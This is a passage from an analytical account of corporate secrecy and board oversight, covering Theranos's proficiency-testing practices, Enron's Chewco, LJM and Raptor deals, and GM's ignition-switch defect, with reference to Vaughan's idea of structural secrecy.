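Carreyrou reported that in early 2014, Theranos employees split some of the samples and ran one half on Edisons and the other on commercial machines. The Edisons and the commercial machines gave different results for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and a prostate cancer test. At the time, Theranos routinely used Edisons for all four tests on patients. Senior laboratory staff took both sets of results to Balwani, and one staff member asked which set to report.

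Balwani replied, copying Holmes, that he was "extremely irritated" by people without legal training taking legal positions, and that the samples "should have never run on Edisons to begin with." Former employees said he then ordered staff to keep proficiency samples off the Edisons and report only the results from the commercial machines.

The organizations that ran the tests were now grading machines that Theranos had bought, rather than the machines it had built and was using to produce patients' results. Volkswagen had needed software to recognize an official test, but Theranos's staff knew which samples came from the testing organizations.

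Theranos's general counsel responded to this by telling Carreyrou that the Edison had no peer group, because no other laboratory owned one, and that preservatives in the samples could distort its results. Both points are plausible, but the staff didn't need a peer group to see a disagreement between two machines in their own laboratory. To check whether preservatives were to blame, the company could have split fresh blood from volunteers between the same two machines and looked for the same gap. Whatever the reason for the new procedure, a pass under it gave no information about the Edison's accuracy.

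Theranos later said in a statement that federal inspectors had made no finding of "cheating" in proficiency tests, which is weaker than a finding that it had followed the rules. The inspectors came from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees laboratories. *Proposed Sanctions* (2016), a letter from CMS to the company, criticized how Theranos had graded itself on troponin, a protein that doctors measure to detect heart attacks. The laboratory had used a commercial Siemens machine, found no peer group for it, and worked out its own acceptable range. When CMS compared the results with those of all participating laboratories, four out of five were unacceptable.

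The letter also repeated a finding that Theranos had no quality-control procedure for the Edison before May 15, 2014, eight months after the launch. The laboratory did run checks before then, but it could not show the agency what rules it had used for how often to run them or what counted as a failure.

### Directors who did not ask

In October 2015 the Theranos board had twelve members, according to Fortune (2015), including two former secretaries of state, Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, a former secretary of defense, two former senators, an admiral and a general. One of the former senators was a surgeon and another director was a former epidemiologist, but neither background made them experts in laboratory machines. Nearly all the outside directors had come to the company through Shultz (Fortune, 2014), so they were less independent of one another than their titles suggested.

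The directors had little power over Holmes. Between 2013 and 2015 she received shares with extra votes that gave her almost complete voting control, so she could have replaced any director who turned against her. She and Balwani also acted as the board's two-person executive committee, according to Fortune (2016).

An earlier board had been in a stronger position. Avie Tevanian, a director, became suspicious when promised revenue did not arrive and management would not show him its contracts with drug companies. He raised this with the board, and Theranos threatened to sue him and forced him out, according to You Exec's summary of Carreyrou's book. In 2008 the directors received similar complaints from inside the company and asked Holmes to step down. She talked them out of it and soon afterward fired the person who had complained.

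The evidence for this episode is a journalist's reconstruction, which is weaker than the evidence for the rest of the case. If the account is right, the directors had the information and the votes to act, but changed their minds after hearing from the person under suspicion. Anyone at Theranos thinking of going to the board would have learned from this that the directors might not protect them.

Later directors got polished material. James Mattis, a retired general who joined the board in 2013, saw an 89-page slide presentation at his first meeting, according to KRDO. One slide, titled "Validation of Theranos", quoted Johns Hopkins Medicine calling the technology "novel and sound". According to prosecutors, Johns Hopkins had never validated the machine and had relied on information from Theranos. Mattis was reassured because he thought respected outsiders, not just Holmes, were vouching for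 the technology.

Mattis had invested his own money in Theranos. When prosecutors asked him about its use of other companies' analyzers, he said that knowing of it "would have tempered my enthusiasm significantly", according to KTVU's *Former Secretary of Defense James Mattis testifies in Theranos trial*. He also told the jury, "Looking back now I'm disappointed in the level of transparency," as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Defense Chief Trusted Holmes, Says He Was Misled on Theranos* (2021).

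Two other directors testified in an investor's lawsuit in 2017. According to Bloomberg (2017), Gary Roughead, the admiral, had known that Theranos sometimes used commercial analyzers, but learned only from the press how much it relied on them. Even then he did not ask Holmes directly whether her system worked. Shultz had assumed it did. "I didn't probe into it," he said. "It didn't occur to me."

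Shultz had a source inside Theranos, which most directors lack. His grandson Tyler worked there and warned him in 2014, according to Longreads (2016). Shultz testified that he believed Holmes. If he did, he was not wilfully blind. A company spokesperson said that none of the three former directors who testified in that lawsuit had claimed to be misled, but many people who never asked a question would not claim that either.

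Axios (2017) reported that by March 2017, almost a year and a half after the first newspaper article, Theranos had not commissioned an outside investigation of its technology.

### Three people from the laboratory

Adam Rosendorff, who became laboratory director in April 2013, warned Holmes before the September launch that the company's own tests weren't ready. Several scientists resigned at about the same time because they did not want unreliable devices used on patients. When one of them, Surekha Gangakhedkar, raised the problems, Holmes said she had made a promise to Walgreens and had little choice.

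Erika Cheung tested patients' samples on the Edison from October 2013 to April 2014, before the laboratory had a quality-control procedure for the device. She saw quality-control checks fail at an alarming rate and commercial machines run most of the tests. She later testified that executives often told staff to hide things from regulators, vendors and visitors.

Tyler Shultz took similar concerns directly to Holmes in early 2014. In March, using the name Colin Ramirez, he wrote to New York State's public health laboratory, which ran a proficiency testing (PT) program that included Theranos. An official replied that what he described sounded like "a form of PT cheating". The state received a formal complaint in April and forwarded it to the federal agency. Federal inspectors arrived about seventeen months later.

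Rosendorff left in November 2014. He had become uncomfortable vouching for results he did not trust, and he took steps to preserve evidence. Theranos replaced him with Balwani's dermatologist, who visited the laboratory twice and worked about ten hours in a year.

In spring 2015 Holmes and Balwani learned that Carreyrou was investigating them for the *Wall Street Journal*. By May they had identified Tyler Shultz, Cheung and Rosendorff as his likely sources. Holmes tried to silence them with threats of lawsuits and tried to stop the article. She admitted at her trial that she had been "aggressive".

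The company also changed its practices and public claims before anyone published the story. It had stopped using the Edison on patients by July 2015, and it deleted from its website the claim that many tests needed only a few drops of blood. Its general counsel told Carreyrou the deletion was for "marketing accuracy".

Cheung wrote to the federal agency in September 2015, "I'm ashamed of myself for not filing this complaint sooner." Inspectors arrived unannounced that month. The agency called its visit a "recertification and complaint survey", so it was partly a routine inspection and partly a response to complaints.

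Carreyrou's article appeared on October 15, 2015, while the inspection was under way. It drew on four former employees, internal emails, and patients and doctors with suspicious results. Holmes then said on live television that Theranos's own device could run every test the company offered, although the company had stopped using the device three months earlier.

In January 2016 the agency told Theranos that its laboratory put patients in "immediate jeopardy". The jeopardy finding, the most serious, concerned hematology (the testing of blood cells and clotting), and Theranos stressed that it did not apply to the whole laboratory. But the inspectors had also found quality-control failures on the Edison and on modified commercial machines. In March the agency rejected the company's plan to correct its problems.

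Kingshuk Das, the laboratory director Holmes had hired that winter, went through the old records. Among other errors, he found that the Edison had given women prostate test results that only men should have. He told Holmes that the inspectors had seen only a sample of the problems. In March 2016 Theranos voided every result the device had produced in 2014 and 2015, between 50,000 and 60,000 of them. It closed its clinical laboratory late that year and dissolved in 2018.

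### How well the division worked

Compartmentalization helped Holmes with people outside the laboratory. Between late 2013 and 2015, Theranos raised more than $700 million from investors, who could not compare what she told them with what technicians and finance staff knew.

Dividing the staff didn't hide the problem from the people who ran the machines. Within about six months of the launch, Cheung and Tyler Shultz, both junior employees, had understood the central problem and told Holmes. She conceded at her trial that the federal inspection had proved them right about quality control. Theranos could keep an Arizona technician away from the Edison, but somebody had to see the results when it tested patients on the device.

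After that, Theranos kept the secret mostly by controlling where complaints could go. Inside the company, every complaint ended with Holmes or Balwani. The scientists who resigned in 2013 took their knowledge with them, and new employees had to discover the same faults again. Tyler Shultz went around his managers twice, once to a director and once to a regulator, but neither complaint produced any visible result for more than a year.

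Theranos was still exposed much faster than Volkswagen. By August 2013, Holmes was hiding from Walgreens that Theranos used other companies' machines, and public exposure came two years and two months later. The scientists objected at almost the same time as the hiding began. Doctors and nurses began complaining about results in late 2013, so the first signs outside the company appeared within months. If the count starts with Holmes's first claims to Walgreens in 2010, which prosecutors treated as part of the same fraud, the secret lasted about five years.

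One reason for the difference may be that the laboratory staff could picture the victims. Cheung testified that she would not have let her mother or sister take the tests. A Volkswagen engineer could know that extra pollution harmed people without knowing who they were. But the two companies differed in many other ways, and two cases can't show whether this explanation is right.

### The criminal cases

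In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of conspiring to defraud investors and of three counts of wire fraud against them. It acquitted her on the charges of defrauding patients and could not agree on three other counts involving investors. A second jury convicted Balwani on all twelve counts, including those involving patients. The judge sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155.

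The Court of Appeals upheld both convictions, both sentences and a $452 million restitution order in February 2025. In December it amended its opinion and refused to rehear the case. A petition to the US Supreme Court, apparently Balwani's, followed in May 2026.

Holmes asked the Trump administration to shorten her sentence, according to ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence* (2026). She is due to move from prison to a halfway house in Texas on August 23, 2027, according to WPXI's *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes will transfer to halfway house in 2027* (2026).

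## Disclosed to the board but not understood: Enron

Enron's directors saw and approved written proposals for many of the deals that later sank the company, whereas Theranos's directors saw no independent data on its device. The Houston company had moved from running pipelines and power plants to trading energy contracts. It reported $100 billion in revenue for 2000 and had more than 20,000 employees. On December 2, 2001, Enron filed for what CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) called the largest bankruptcy in American history.

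Two investigations reconstructed what Enron's board had known. The board commissioned the first, published as *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002). William Powers, a law school dean, and Raymond Troubh joined the board only after the scandal broke. Herbert Winokur had chaired the board's finance committee, so the other two alone wrote the parts that judge the directors. The three could not compel anyone to talk, and several central figures refused. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, drew on subpoenas, a million pages of documents and interviews with 13 directors.

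### Keeping debt off the accounts

In the late 1990s Enron was spending heavily on projects that would earn little for years. Borrowing more would have threatened the credit rating that its trading business needed, and issuing more shares would have reduced its earnings per share. Enron therefore put many projects into entities whose debts did not appear in its own accounts.

A *special-purpose entity* is a company or partnership that a firm creates for a narrow purpose, such as owning one building and leasing it back to the firm. A company normally has to include in its accounts the debts and losses of any entity it controls. Under the American rules of the time, it could leave out a special-purpose entity if an independent owner controlled the entity, invested an amount equal to at least 3 percent of its assets, and kept that money at risk throughout the deal.

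Suppose such an entity buys a power plant for $100 million. If an outsider puts in $3 million and takes control, the entity can borrow the other $97 million, and the company that set up the deal reports none of that debt. The outsider's $3 million is supposed to show that the entity is independent, because somebody who could lose money has a reason to refuse a bad deal. If the company secretly protects the outsider from loss, the outsider no longer has that reason.

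Many of these arrangements were legal, and Enron's directors knew how heavily the company relied on them. In October 2000 the finance committee saw a chart showing that about $27 billion of Enron's $60 billion in assets belonged to affiliates outside its accounts.

### Chewco: an owner the directors did not know about

Since 1993 Enron had shared an investment partnership called JEDI with CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. In 1997 Enron wanted to buy out CalPERS's share for $383 million. Enron needed a new independent partner to keep JEDI off its accounts.

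Andrew Fastow, who ran Enron's finance group and later became chief financial officer, proposed an entity called Chewco, with himself as manager. Lawyers told him Enron would have to disclose his role to shareholders. Michael Kopper, who worked for Fastow, took his place. Kopper was too junior for the disclosure rule to apply, but he still needed permission from Kenneth Lay, the chairman and chief executive. Lay later said nobody had asked him for it.

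On November 5, 1997, Fastow presented the deal by telephone to the board's executive committee, a small group that handled urgent business. According to the minutes, he described Chewco as unaffiliated with Enron. Kopper was on the call, but the minutes don't mention his part in the deal. Jeffrey Skilling, then Enron's president and a director, said he believed he had discussed Kopper's role with the board at some point. None of the other directors Powers and colleagues interviewed remembered this.

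Chewco also failed the 3 percent test. It needed about $11.5 million of outside money, but Enron found no investor willing to provide it. Kopper put in $125,000, and Barclays Bank lent nearly all the rest through two other entities. The bank demanded $6.6 million in cash as security, which JEDI supplied, so more than half of the supposedly independent investment was never at risk.

When Enron added Chewco and JEDI to its accounts in November 2001, it had to cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by $405 million and add $628 million to its reported debt for 2000. By then, Kopper and a friend had received more than $10 million. Powers and colleagues couldn't establish whether Chewco broke the rule through carelessness or because somebody put private interests first. But the directors had little chance of spotting the problem from what Fastow told them.

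### LJM: a conflict of interest the board approved

Two years later Fastow openly asked the board for permission to do something similar himself. On June 28, 1999, the directors held a special meeting by telephone. In one hour they considered a stock split, a corporate jet, a power plant in the Middle East and a partnership called LJM1, which Fastow would manage and which would do business with Enron. They had received the LJM1 proposal by fax three days earlier.

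As chief financial officer, Fastow was supposed to get the best terms for Enron, but as manager of LJM1 he was supposed to get the best terms for its investors. Enron's code of conduct prohibited this conflict of interest unless the chief executive found that it would not harm the company. Lay made that finding, and the board endorsed it. In October the directors approved a larger partnership, LJM2, on similar terms.

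Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had discussed the idea in private. In May 1999 one of its accountants, Benjamin Neuhausen, asked in an email why any director "in his or her right mind" would approve it. David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, agreed that it was a bad idea and said Andersen would insist on approval by Enron's chief executive and board. Andersen was therefore relying on the board as a safeguard, while the directors later said they had relied on Andersen.

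The board required Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, and its chief risk officer, Richard Buy, to approve every LJM deal, and the audit committee to review the deals once a year. In February 2000 the committee's members received one sheet of paper listing eight deals, each described in ten words or less, and spent at most half an hour on it. Causey and Buy each checked only narrow points. According to the Senate subcommittee, neither considered whether the deals were fair to Enron as a whole.

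Near the end of two quarters in 1999, Enron sold interests in seven assets to LJM1 and LJM2. The sales removed the assets from Enron's accounts and in some cases produced a profit for Enron. It later bought back five of the seven. The partnerships made money on every deal, even when the asset seemed to have lost value.

The directors also failed to find out how much Fastow was earning. In October 2000 the finance committee asked Charles LeMaistre, who chaired the compensation committee, to look into it. He didn't want to start gossip, so he asked Enron's head of compensation for information on the outside income of all top officers, without naming Fastow. She did not provide it. He asked again, got nothing and let the matter drop.

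A year later, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported on the partnerships, LeMaistre and another director telephoned Fastow and asked him directly how much he had made from them. He said $45 million. LeMaistre wrote "incredible" in the margin of his notes, and Enron put Fastow on leave the next day.

### Insurance backed by Enron's own stock

A *hedge* is insurance against a change in price. For example, a company that owns shares can pay an outsider to cover the loss if they fall. Enron owned stakes in technology and energy businesses that had risen sharply in value, and every quarter it reported changes in that value as profits or losses. The stakes were too large and too hard to sell for an ordinary hedge, so in 2000 Enron and LJM2 created four special-purpose entities, known as the Raptors, to hedge them.

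The first Raptor used an entity called Talon. Enron gave it Enron stock and contracts to receive more of that stock, with a combined market value of $537 million, plus a $50 million promissory note. LJM2 put in $30 million in cash. This gave Talon $617 million in assets, and in return it owed Enron $400 million.

Talon owed less than it had received because the Enron stock it was given was valued at about 35 percent below the market price. Talon had agreed not to sell the stock for three years, and accountants discount shares with such a restriction. But Enron used the full price when it calculated how much Talon could pay out on a hedge. This left $217 million to cover losses, and all but $30 million of that came from the discount on Enron's own stock.

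If the investments that Talon has insured lose $150 million, the share of the loss that Enron must report depends on Enron's stock price.

| Enron's stock price | What Talon has left after its $400 million debt | What Talon owes on the hedge | Loss Enron must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $217 million | $150 million | None |
| Falls 20 percent | $110 million | $150 million | $40 million |
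| Falls 40 percent | $2 million | $150 million | $148 million |

With a sound outside insurer, the last column would show no loss in any row. Talon could pay only if Enron's stock held up, so the protection was weakest when Enron was already in trouble. Even in the first row, Talon would be paying Enron mostly with stock that Enron had given it. Powers and colleagues wrote that "Enron was hedging with itself." The loss would disappear from the profit figures, but Enron's shareholders would still bear it.

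LJM2, Talon's independent owner, had little reason to object. Under an unwritten understanding, Talon would not insure anything until LJM2 had received at least $41 million. Enron funded this by paying Talon $41 million for an option that would gain value only if Enron's own stock fell. In August 2000, less than four months after the deal's official date, LJM2 had its investment back with a large profit. Enron could keep the Raptors off its accounts only if LJM2's money was at risk, but Fastow later told LJM2's investors that the performance of the hedges did not put their return at risk.

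Enron and Talon agreed on many of their hedges in mid-September but dated them August 3. On that day, shares in Avici Systems, one of the hedged investments, had reached their highest price ever, $162.50. By mid-September they were trading at about $95. Backdating the Avici hedge let Enron offset almost $75 million of losses that had already happened, which no counterparty with its own money at stake would have agreed to cover.

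### What the finance committee heard

On May 1, 2000, Ben Glisan, who became Enron's treasurer that month, and Causey presented the first Raptor to the finance committee. Their chart listed three risks: accounting scrutiny, a large fall in Enron's stock and the possibility that Talon could not pay. A note on the committee's papers, apparently by Enron's corporate secretary, reads, "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L volatility." (P&L means profit and loss.)

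This note describes the main defect, since a hedge is meant to transfer risk. The presentation also mentioned that Talon would hold Enron stock. Causey said Andersen was comfortable with the deal, and the full board approved it the next day. Powers and colleagues concluded that many directors did not understand the Raptors' economics or risks.

Nobody presented the third Raptor to the board. Its only real asset was stock in New Power, a company Enron had created, and it was meant to insure Enron against a fall in that stock. If the stock fell, it would owe more and have less to pay with. New Power's shares lost more than half their value within about six weeks of going public.

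By late 2000 two Raptors owed Enron more than they could pay. To cover the gap at the end of the year, Enron's accountants let the four Raptors guarantee one another for 45 days. By late March 2001 the shortfall had grown to $504 million. Enron should probably have reported a loss of about that size. Instead, it promised the Raptors more than $800 million of its own stock just before the quarter ended and reported a loss of $36.6 million.

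Powers and colleagues found no evidence that management told the board about the shortfall or the rescue. Yet three departments had received daily reports on the problem. Enron employees said that Skilling, by then chief executive, made fixing it a priority and later called one of the accountants to thank him. Skilling said he was only slightly involved.

The Raptors raised Enron's reported earnings. From July 2000 to September 2001 the company reported pre-tax earnings of $1.5 billion, not counting the cost of closing the Raptors. Without them it would have reported $429 million. In the last quarter of 2000 they turned a loss of $176 million into a profit of $286 million.

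### Who was to blame

The record contains both things that directors knew and things that managers did not tell them.

| Matter | What the outside directors had | What they apparently did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Chewco | A diagram showing $11 million of equity from an unnamed source | That an Enron employee ran it |
| LJM partnerships | Fastow's role on both sides of the deals | How much he earned, and that other employees had stakes |
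| First Raptor | A warning about Enron's stock price, and signs that it transferred no economic risk | That LJM2 would get $41 million before any hedging began |
| Third Raptor | Its number on a list of deals in February 2001 | What it was insuring, and with what |
| March 2001 rescue | A chart in April that mentioned a restructuring | The $504 million shortfall |

Powers and colleagues held management mainly responsible for the false accounts. They blamed the board for not asking for more information and not examining what it received, but not for what managers had withheld. Powers told Congress of a "systemic and pervasive attempt" to inflate profits and hide losses, Democracy Now! reported. Skilling's spokeswoman said the findings supported his claim that he had done nothing improper, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*.

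The Senate subcommittee was harder on the directors. It counted more than a dozen warning signs over three years and concluded that the board had knowingly allowed high-risk accounting. At an audit committee meeting in February 1999, for example, Andersen handed out a page that rated several of Enron's accounting practices as high risk. David Duncan, an Andersen partner, wrote in his notes for the meeting that many of the practices "push limits". Another partner confirmed through a lawyer that Duncan had told the committee this. Robert Jaedicke, the committee's chairman and a former accounting professor, did not remember hearing it.

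Andersen had a strong interest in showing that it had warned its client, and the committee never received Duncan's notes. Even on Andersen's account, the auditors recommended no change. In February 2001, 14 Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They talked about Fastow's conflict of interest and the size of the LJM deals, and decided to keep Enron. A week later, Duncan assured the audit committee that Andersen had reviewed Enron's disclosures of such deals and would approve the accounts without reservation.

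All 13 directors who spoke to the Senate subcommittee rejected the finding that they had failed in their duties. They said they had reasonably relied on management, Andersen and Enron's lawyers. Winokur called being a director a "part-time job" and argued that nobody could blame the board for problems others had hidden from it.

This defense is convincing for Chewco and mostly convincing for the March 2001 shortfall. It is much weaker for LJM, because the directors knew about the conflict from the start and had taken on part of the job of controlling it. The offering document for LJM2 promoted Fastow's inside knowledge of Enron as an advantage for investors and named Kopper and Glisan as managers. No director could recall asking to read it. One received a copy in the mail as a potential investor and threw it away.

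The directors missed another chance in August 2001, when they heard that Fastow had sold his interest in LJM2. The buyer was Kopper, but the directors took the sale to mean that the conflict was over and did not ask who had bought the interest.

The directors also had reasons not to press management. In 2000 Enron valued each director's pay at about $350,000, more than twice the average for large American companies, and several directors had other financial ties to the company. The board almost always voted unanimously and did not meet without managers present. A director in this position would have found it awkward to be the only one demanding answers, though these facts don't show that anyone kept quiet for money.

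The Department of Justice listed the Powers report among its sources for the criminal complaint against Fastow, who pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2004. In 2006 a jury convicted Skilling and Lay of fraud and conspiracy. Lay died before sentencing, so the judge vacated his conviction. The verdicts support the directors' claim that they were dealing with dishonest managers, but the jury did not have to decide whether the directors should have noticed.

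### Outsiders who read the accounts

Outsiders knew much less than the board, but some became suspicious. In September 2000 Jonathan Weil reported in the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* that much of the recent profit at large energy traders, including Enron, consisted of gains they had estimated but not yet received in cash. The article was about how these companies valued their contracts and did not mention the Raptors.

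It caught the attention of James Chanos, a short seller. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price, so they profit from finding overvalued companies. Chanos studied Enron's filings and began betting against the company that November. He later told Congress that he had repeatedly read the notes about Enron's deals with a senior officer's partnerships but could not work out what they meant.

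The notes to Enron's accounts disclosed that the LJM partnerships existed. Powers and colleagues called these disclosures "obtuse" and found that Enron had written them partly to avoid revealing Fastow's financial interest. In Pozen's terms, LJM was a shallow secret because a careful reader could see that Enron was leaving something out, while Chewco was a deep secret because nothing in the accounts suggested that an employee ran it.

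In March 2001 Bethany McLean asked in her *Fortune* article "Is Enron Overpriced?" how the company made its money, though she did not accuse it of fraud. Like Weil and Chanos, she could see that the published figures didn't explain Enron's profits. None of the three could check what was missing the way the West Virginia researchers tested Volkswagen's cars, because the evidence was in contracts that Enron did not publish.

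### Sherron Watkins and the warnings before hers

By then several employees had objected. Vincent Kaminski, who led Enron's research group, said that in 1999 he had strongly advised Buy against the first LJM deal, an early version of the Raptors, because Fastow had a conflict of interest and the hedge was backed by Enron's own stock. Buy did not remember the conversation. In March 2000 Jeffrey McMahon, the treasurer, went to Skilling with serious concerns about LJM. McMahon said he told Skilling that Fastow was pressuring employees who negotiated with the partnerships, but he and Skilling disagree about parts of the conversation.

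That September, Stuart Zisman, a lawyer in one of Enron's trading units, wrote that most of the investments going into the Raptors were bad. He warned that people might think Enron was cooking its books. Senior colleagues believed he was wrong and took no further action. Zisman told them that he didn't know whether Enron had chosen only bad investments.

These objections went to managers, and there is no sign that any reached the outside directors. The board had regular contact with fewer than a dozen senior officers, including Fastow, Causey, Buy and Skilling. Someone who wanted to warn the directors about these men would have had to bypass them.

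Skilling resigned suddenly in August 2001, and Lay took over again as chief executive. The next day Sherron Watkins, a vice president who worked for Fastow, wrote Lay a letter saying she was "incredibly nervous" that Enron would collapse in accounting scandals. She singled out the Raptors, whose outside investors had nothing at risk, she said, and which depended on Enron's stock. She wrote that many accountants, including Andersen's, had "blessed the accounting treatment", but that this would not protect Enron if the public ever learned the details.

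Watkins had correctly identified the problem. But Lay had approved the LJM arrangement and three of the Raptors, so she was asking him to investigate his own decisions. He gave the job to Vinson & Elkins, Enron's regular outside law firm. Its lawyers had prepared the documents for the Raptors, and they did not reexamine Andersen's accounting advice, which was what Watkins was questioning.

The outside directors first heard of the letter on October 8. According to their interviews with the Senate subcommittee, company officers said it came from an anonymous employee and concerned LJM and similar deals. Nobody mentioned what it said about the Raptors. The law firm reported that its preliminary review had found nothing worth investigating further. Lay took part in the discussion but apparently did not tell the directors about the writer's accounting concerns. No director asked who had written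 the letter, and none saw it until after the company began to collapse.

At the same meeting, managers told the board that Enron was closing the Raptors and would take a charge of about $800 million. Most directors left thinking the company was still on track. Lay and another executive had ordered the closure in September, after Causey told them about the Raptors' problems. Watkins's letter may have influenced them, but the falling stock price had already left the Raptors hundreds of millions of dollars short again.

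On October 16 Enron announced an after-tax charge of $544 million. It also cut shareholders' equity, the value of its assets minus its debts, by $1.2 billion, mostly to correct an accounting error that Andersen had earlier approved. Most directors learned of the cut from the press. On November 8 Enron announced it would correct its accounts back to 1997 because of Chewco and the first LJM deal. A planned merger with another energy company, Dynegy, fell through, and the rating agencies lowered Enron's credit rating below investment grade. Enron went bankrupt within weeks.

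A more honest review in August would have given the directors about two more months to act. It could not have recovered the investment losses, and telling investors about them would probably have driven the stock down sooner. By then Enron had been hiding losses for at least a year, and lenders and trading partners had been relying on its false accounts.

Chewco's true ownership stayed hidden from the board for four years, from November 1997 until the autumn of 2001. The board learned of the losses behind the $504 million shortfall after a little over six months. These losses came out sooner mainly because the Raptors depended on Enron's stock price, which the company could not control. The stock was trading at $68 when Enron set up the first Raptor and at $27 when it closed them all. If the stock had kept rising, the Raptors, three of which the directors had already approved, could have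 gone on hiding losses.

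## Defects that were never reported upward: General Motors and Boeing

Enron's managers told the directors about many of their deals but left out important facts. At General Motors (GM), engineers and lawyers dealt with a fatal defect for more than a decade without the directors hearing about it, though for most of that time few of those involved thought they were keeping a secret. Boeing's directors also knew little about a dangerous feature of the 737 MAX airliner, but Boeing has admitted that its employees misled a regulator.

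### Structural secrecy

Vaughan developed the idea of structural secrecy in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hours earlier, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, had warned that the boosters' rubber seals might fail in the cold and advised against launching below 53°F. The company's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and it was 36°F at liftoff, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

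The apparent violations that Vaughan first assumed were managers breaking rules to keep to the schedule turned out to be "completely consistent with NASA rules", as she put it in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*. Seals had been damaged on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and engineers and managers had gradually come to treat the damage as normal. Poor communication between the layers of NASA's administration, which Vaughan calls structural secrecy, made this worse, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

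Diane Vaughan's 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, traces NASA's failure to pass warnings upward to ordinary features of large organizations. Each level of NASA got a shorter version of what the level below knew. Specialists wrote documents that people outside their field could not judge. Once engineers had formally accepted a risk, they had less reason to raise it again with their superiors. The officials who gave final approval for the launch never heard about the objections engineers had raised the night before.

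One way to tell structural secrecy from a plan to hide is to imagine a senior person asking the right question. Staff with nothing to hide will try to answer, though they may have to collect the answer from several departments, while anyone hiding something will lie or evade. Volkswagen's engineers designed their software to deceive, so they were clearly hiding something. GM's staff are harder to place because their answers changed over the years.

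### A switch that turned too easily

The main account of the GM case comes from Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom the company hired in 2014 to investigate. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents. A second account is the statement of facts that GM accepted in 2015 to avoid prosecution. Prosecutors attached it to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015).

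In 2001 a GM engineer, Ray DeGiorgio, set the specifications for the ignition switch of a new small car, the Saturn Ion. They required a torque, or twisting force, of at least 15 newton-centimeters to turn the key from "Run" to "Accessory", roughly what a 1.5-kilogram weight would exert if hung one centimeter from the center of the lock. A small spring-loaded plunger inside the switch provided the resistance.

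Early versions of the switch repeatedly failed the supplier's tests. Fixing them could have caused delays, extra costs and electrical problems. In early 2002 DeGiorgio wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told the supplier to carry on. GM put the switch into the Ion that year and into the Chevrolet Cobalt in 2004.

A heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could now turn the key while the car was moving. The engine then stopped, and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The airbag control module also lost power, so the airbags might not inflate in a crash.

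Drivers and journalists soon noticed the stalling. In June 2005 two GM safety executives drove a Cobalt and found that a knee could switch it off. GM acknowledged the problem in a press statement, advised drivers to take unnecessary items off their key rings, and told a newspaper that it did not consider this a safety issue. The stalling was therefore public nine years before the recall, but the effect on the airbags was not. Valukas (2014), in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, told the Senate that the engineers investigating the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand this effect.

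Other people at GM had known since 2001 that the airbags would not work if the module lost power. GM's notice to dealers in February 2005 mentioned a "loss of electrical systems". Anyone who put these facts together would have seen the danger, but different people knew each one.

### How the label decided who would hear

GM engineers treated the stalling as a matter of customer convenience, so they could weigh it against the cost of a fix. If they had treated it as a safety defect, GM would have had to report it to the American regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), within five working days.

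They opened an inquiry in November 2004, the first of six in about five years, and closed it the following March because no solution made "an acceptable business case". One option, a change to the head of the key, would have cost less than a dollar a car. The manager in charge of the Cobalt's performance disagreed because he thought losing power steering and brakes could be dangerous and that cost should not matter. He did not know about the airbags either.

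A committee of engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle was supposed to catch connections of this kind. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) found that on March 1, 2005, the committee saw a presentation with two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. That summer the problem entered the first stage of GM's recall process, where managers decided it was not a safety matter and took it no further. The question never reached the three vice presidents whose votes were needed for a recall.

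According to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), Valukas wrote that the switch went through an "astonishing number of committees" but that he could not work out who had made the decisions. Employees called the habits behind this the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan that nobody intended to carry out, and the "GM salute", in which people crossed their arms and pointed outward to show that somebody else was responsible.

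Some employees did see that stalling was dangerous. In October 2005 one of them was driving a Chevrolet Impala at 45 miles per hour when it hit a pothole and shut off. She wrote to colleagues, "I think this is a serious safety problem," and predicted a big recall. GM recalled that model in June 2014. Two days later, a congressman read her email aloud at a hearing, as recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016). Another employee, Steven Oakley, told Valukas's team that he had been reluctant to push hard on safety because he believed GM had forced out his predecessor for doing so. Fear of this kind stops information as effectively as ignorance or a deliberate plan to hide it.

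At least one omission was deliberate. When GM sent dealers a fuller bulletin in late 2005, a senior manager ordered that the word "stall" be left out, although he knew customers would use it. As a result, a dealer who searched for "stall" would not find the bulletin. GM later admitted that the manager wanted to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. He seems to have believed the defect was harmless, but he was still keeping a fact from a regulator. Only about 430 customers received the key insert the bulletin recommended.

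### The part number

In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a longer plunger, which made the switch much harder to turn. Accepted practice at GM was to give a changed part a new number, but he told the supplier to keep the old number, so nobody could tell the old and new switches apart without opening them.

This confused GM's investigators for years. From 2007 an engineer tracked Cobalt crashes in which the airbags had not inflated, and noticed that the pattern stopped with the 2008 models. If the switch had never changed, it could hardly explain that difference. In early 2012 an investigator asked DeGiorgio whether any change might explain it, and he said no.

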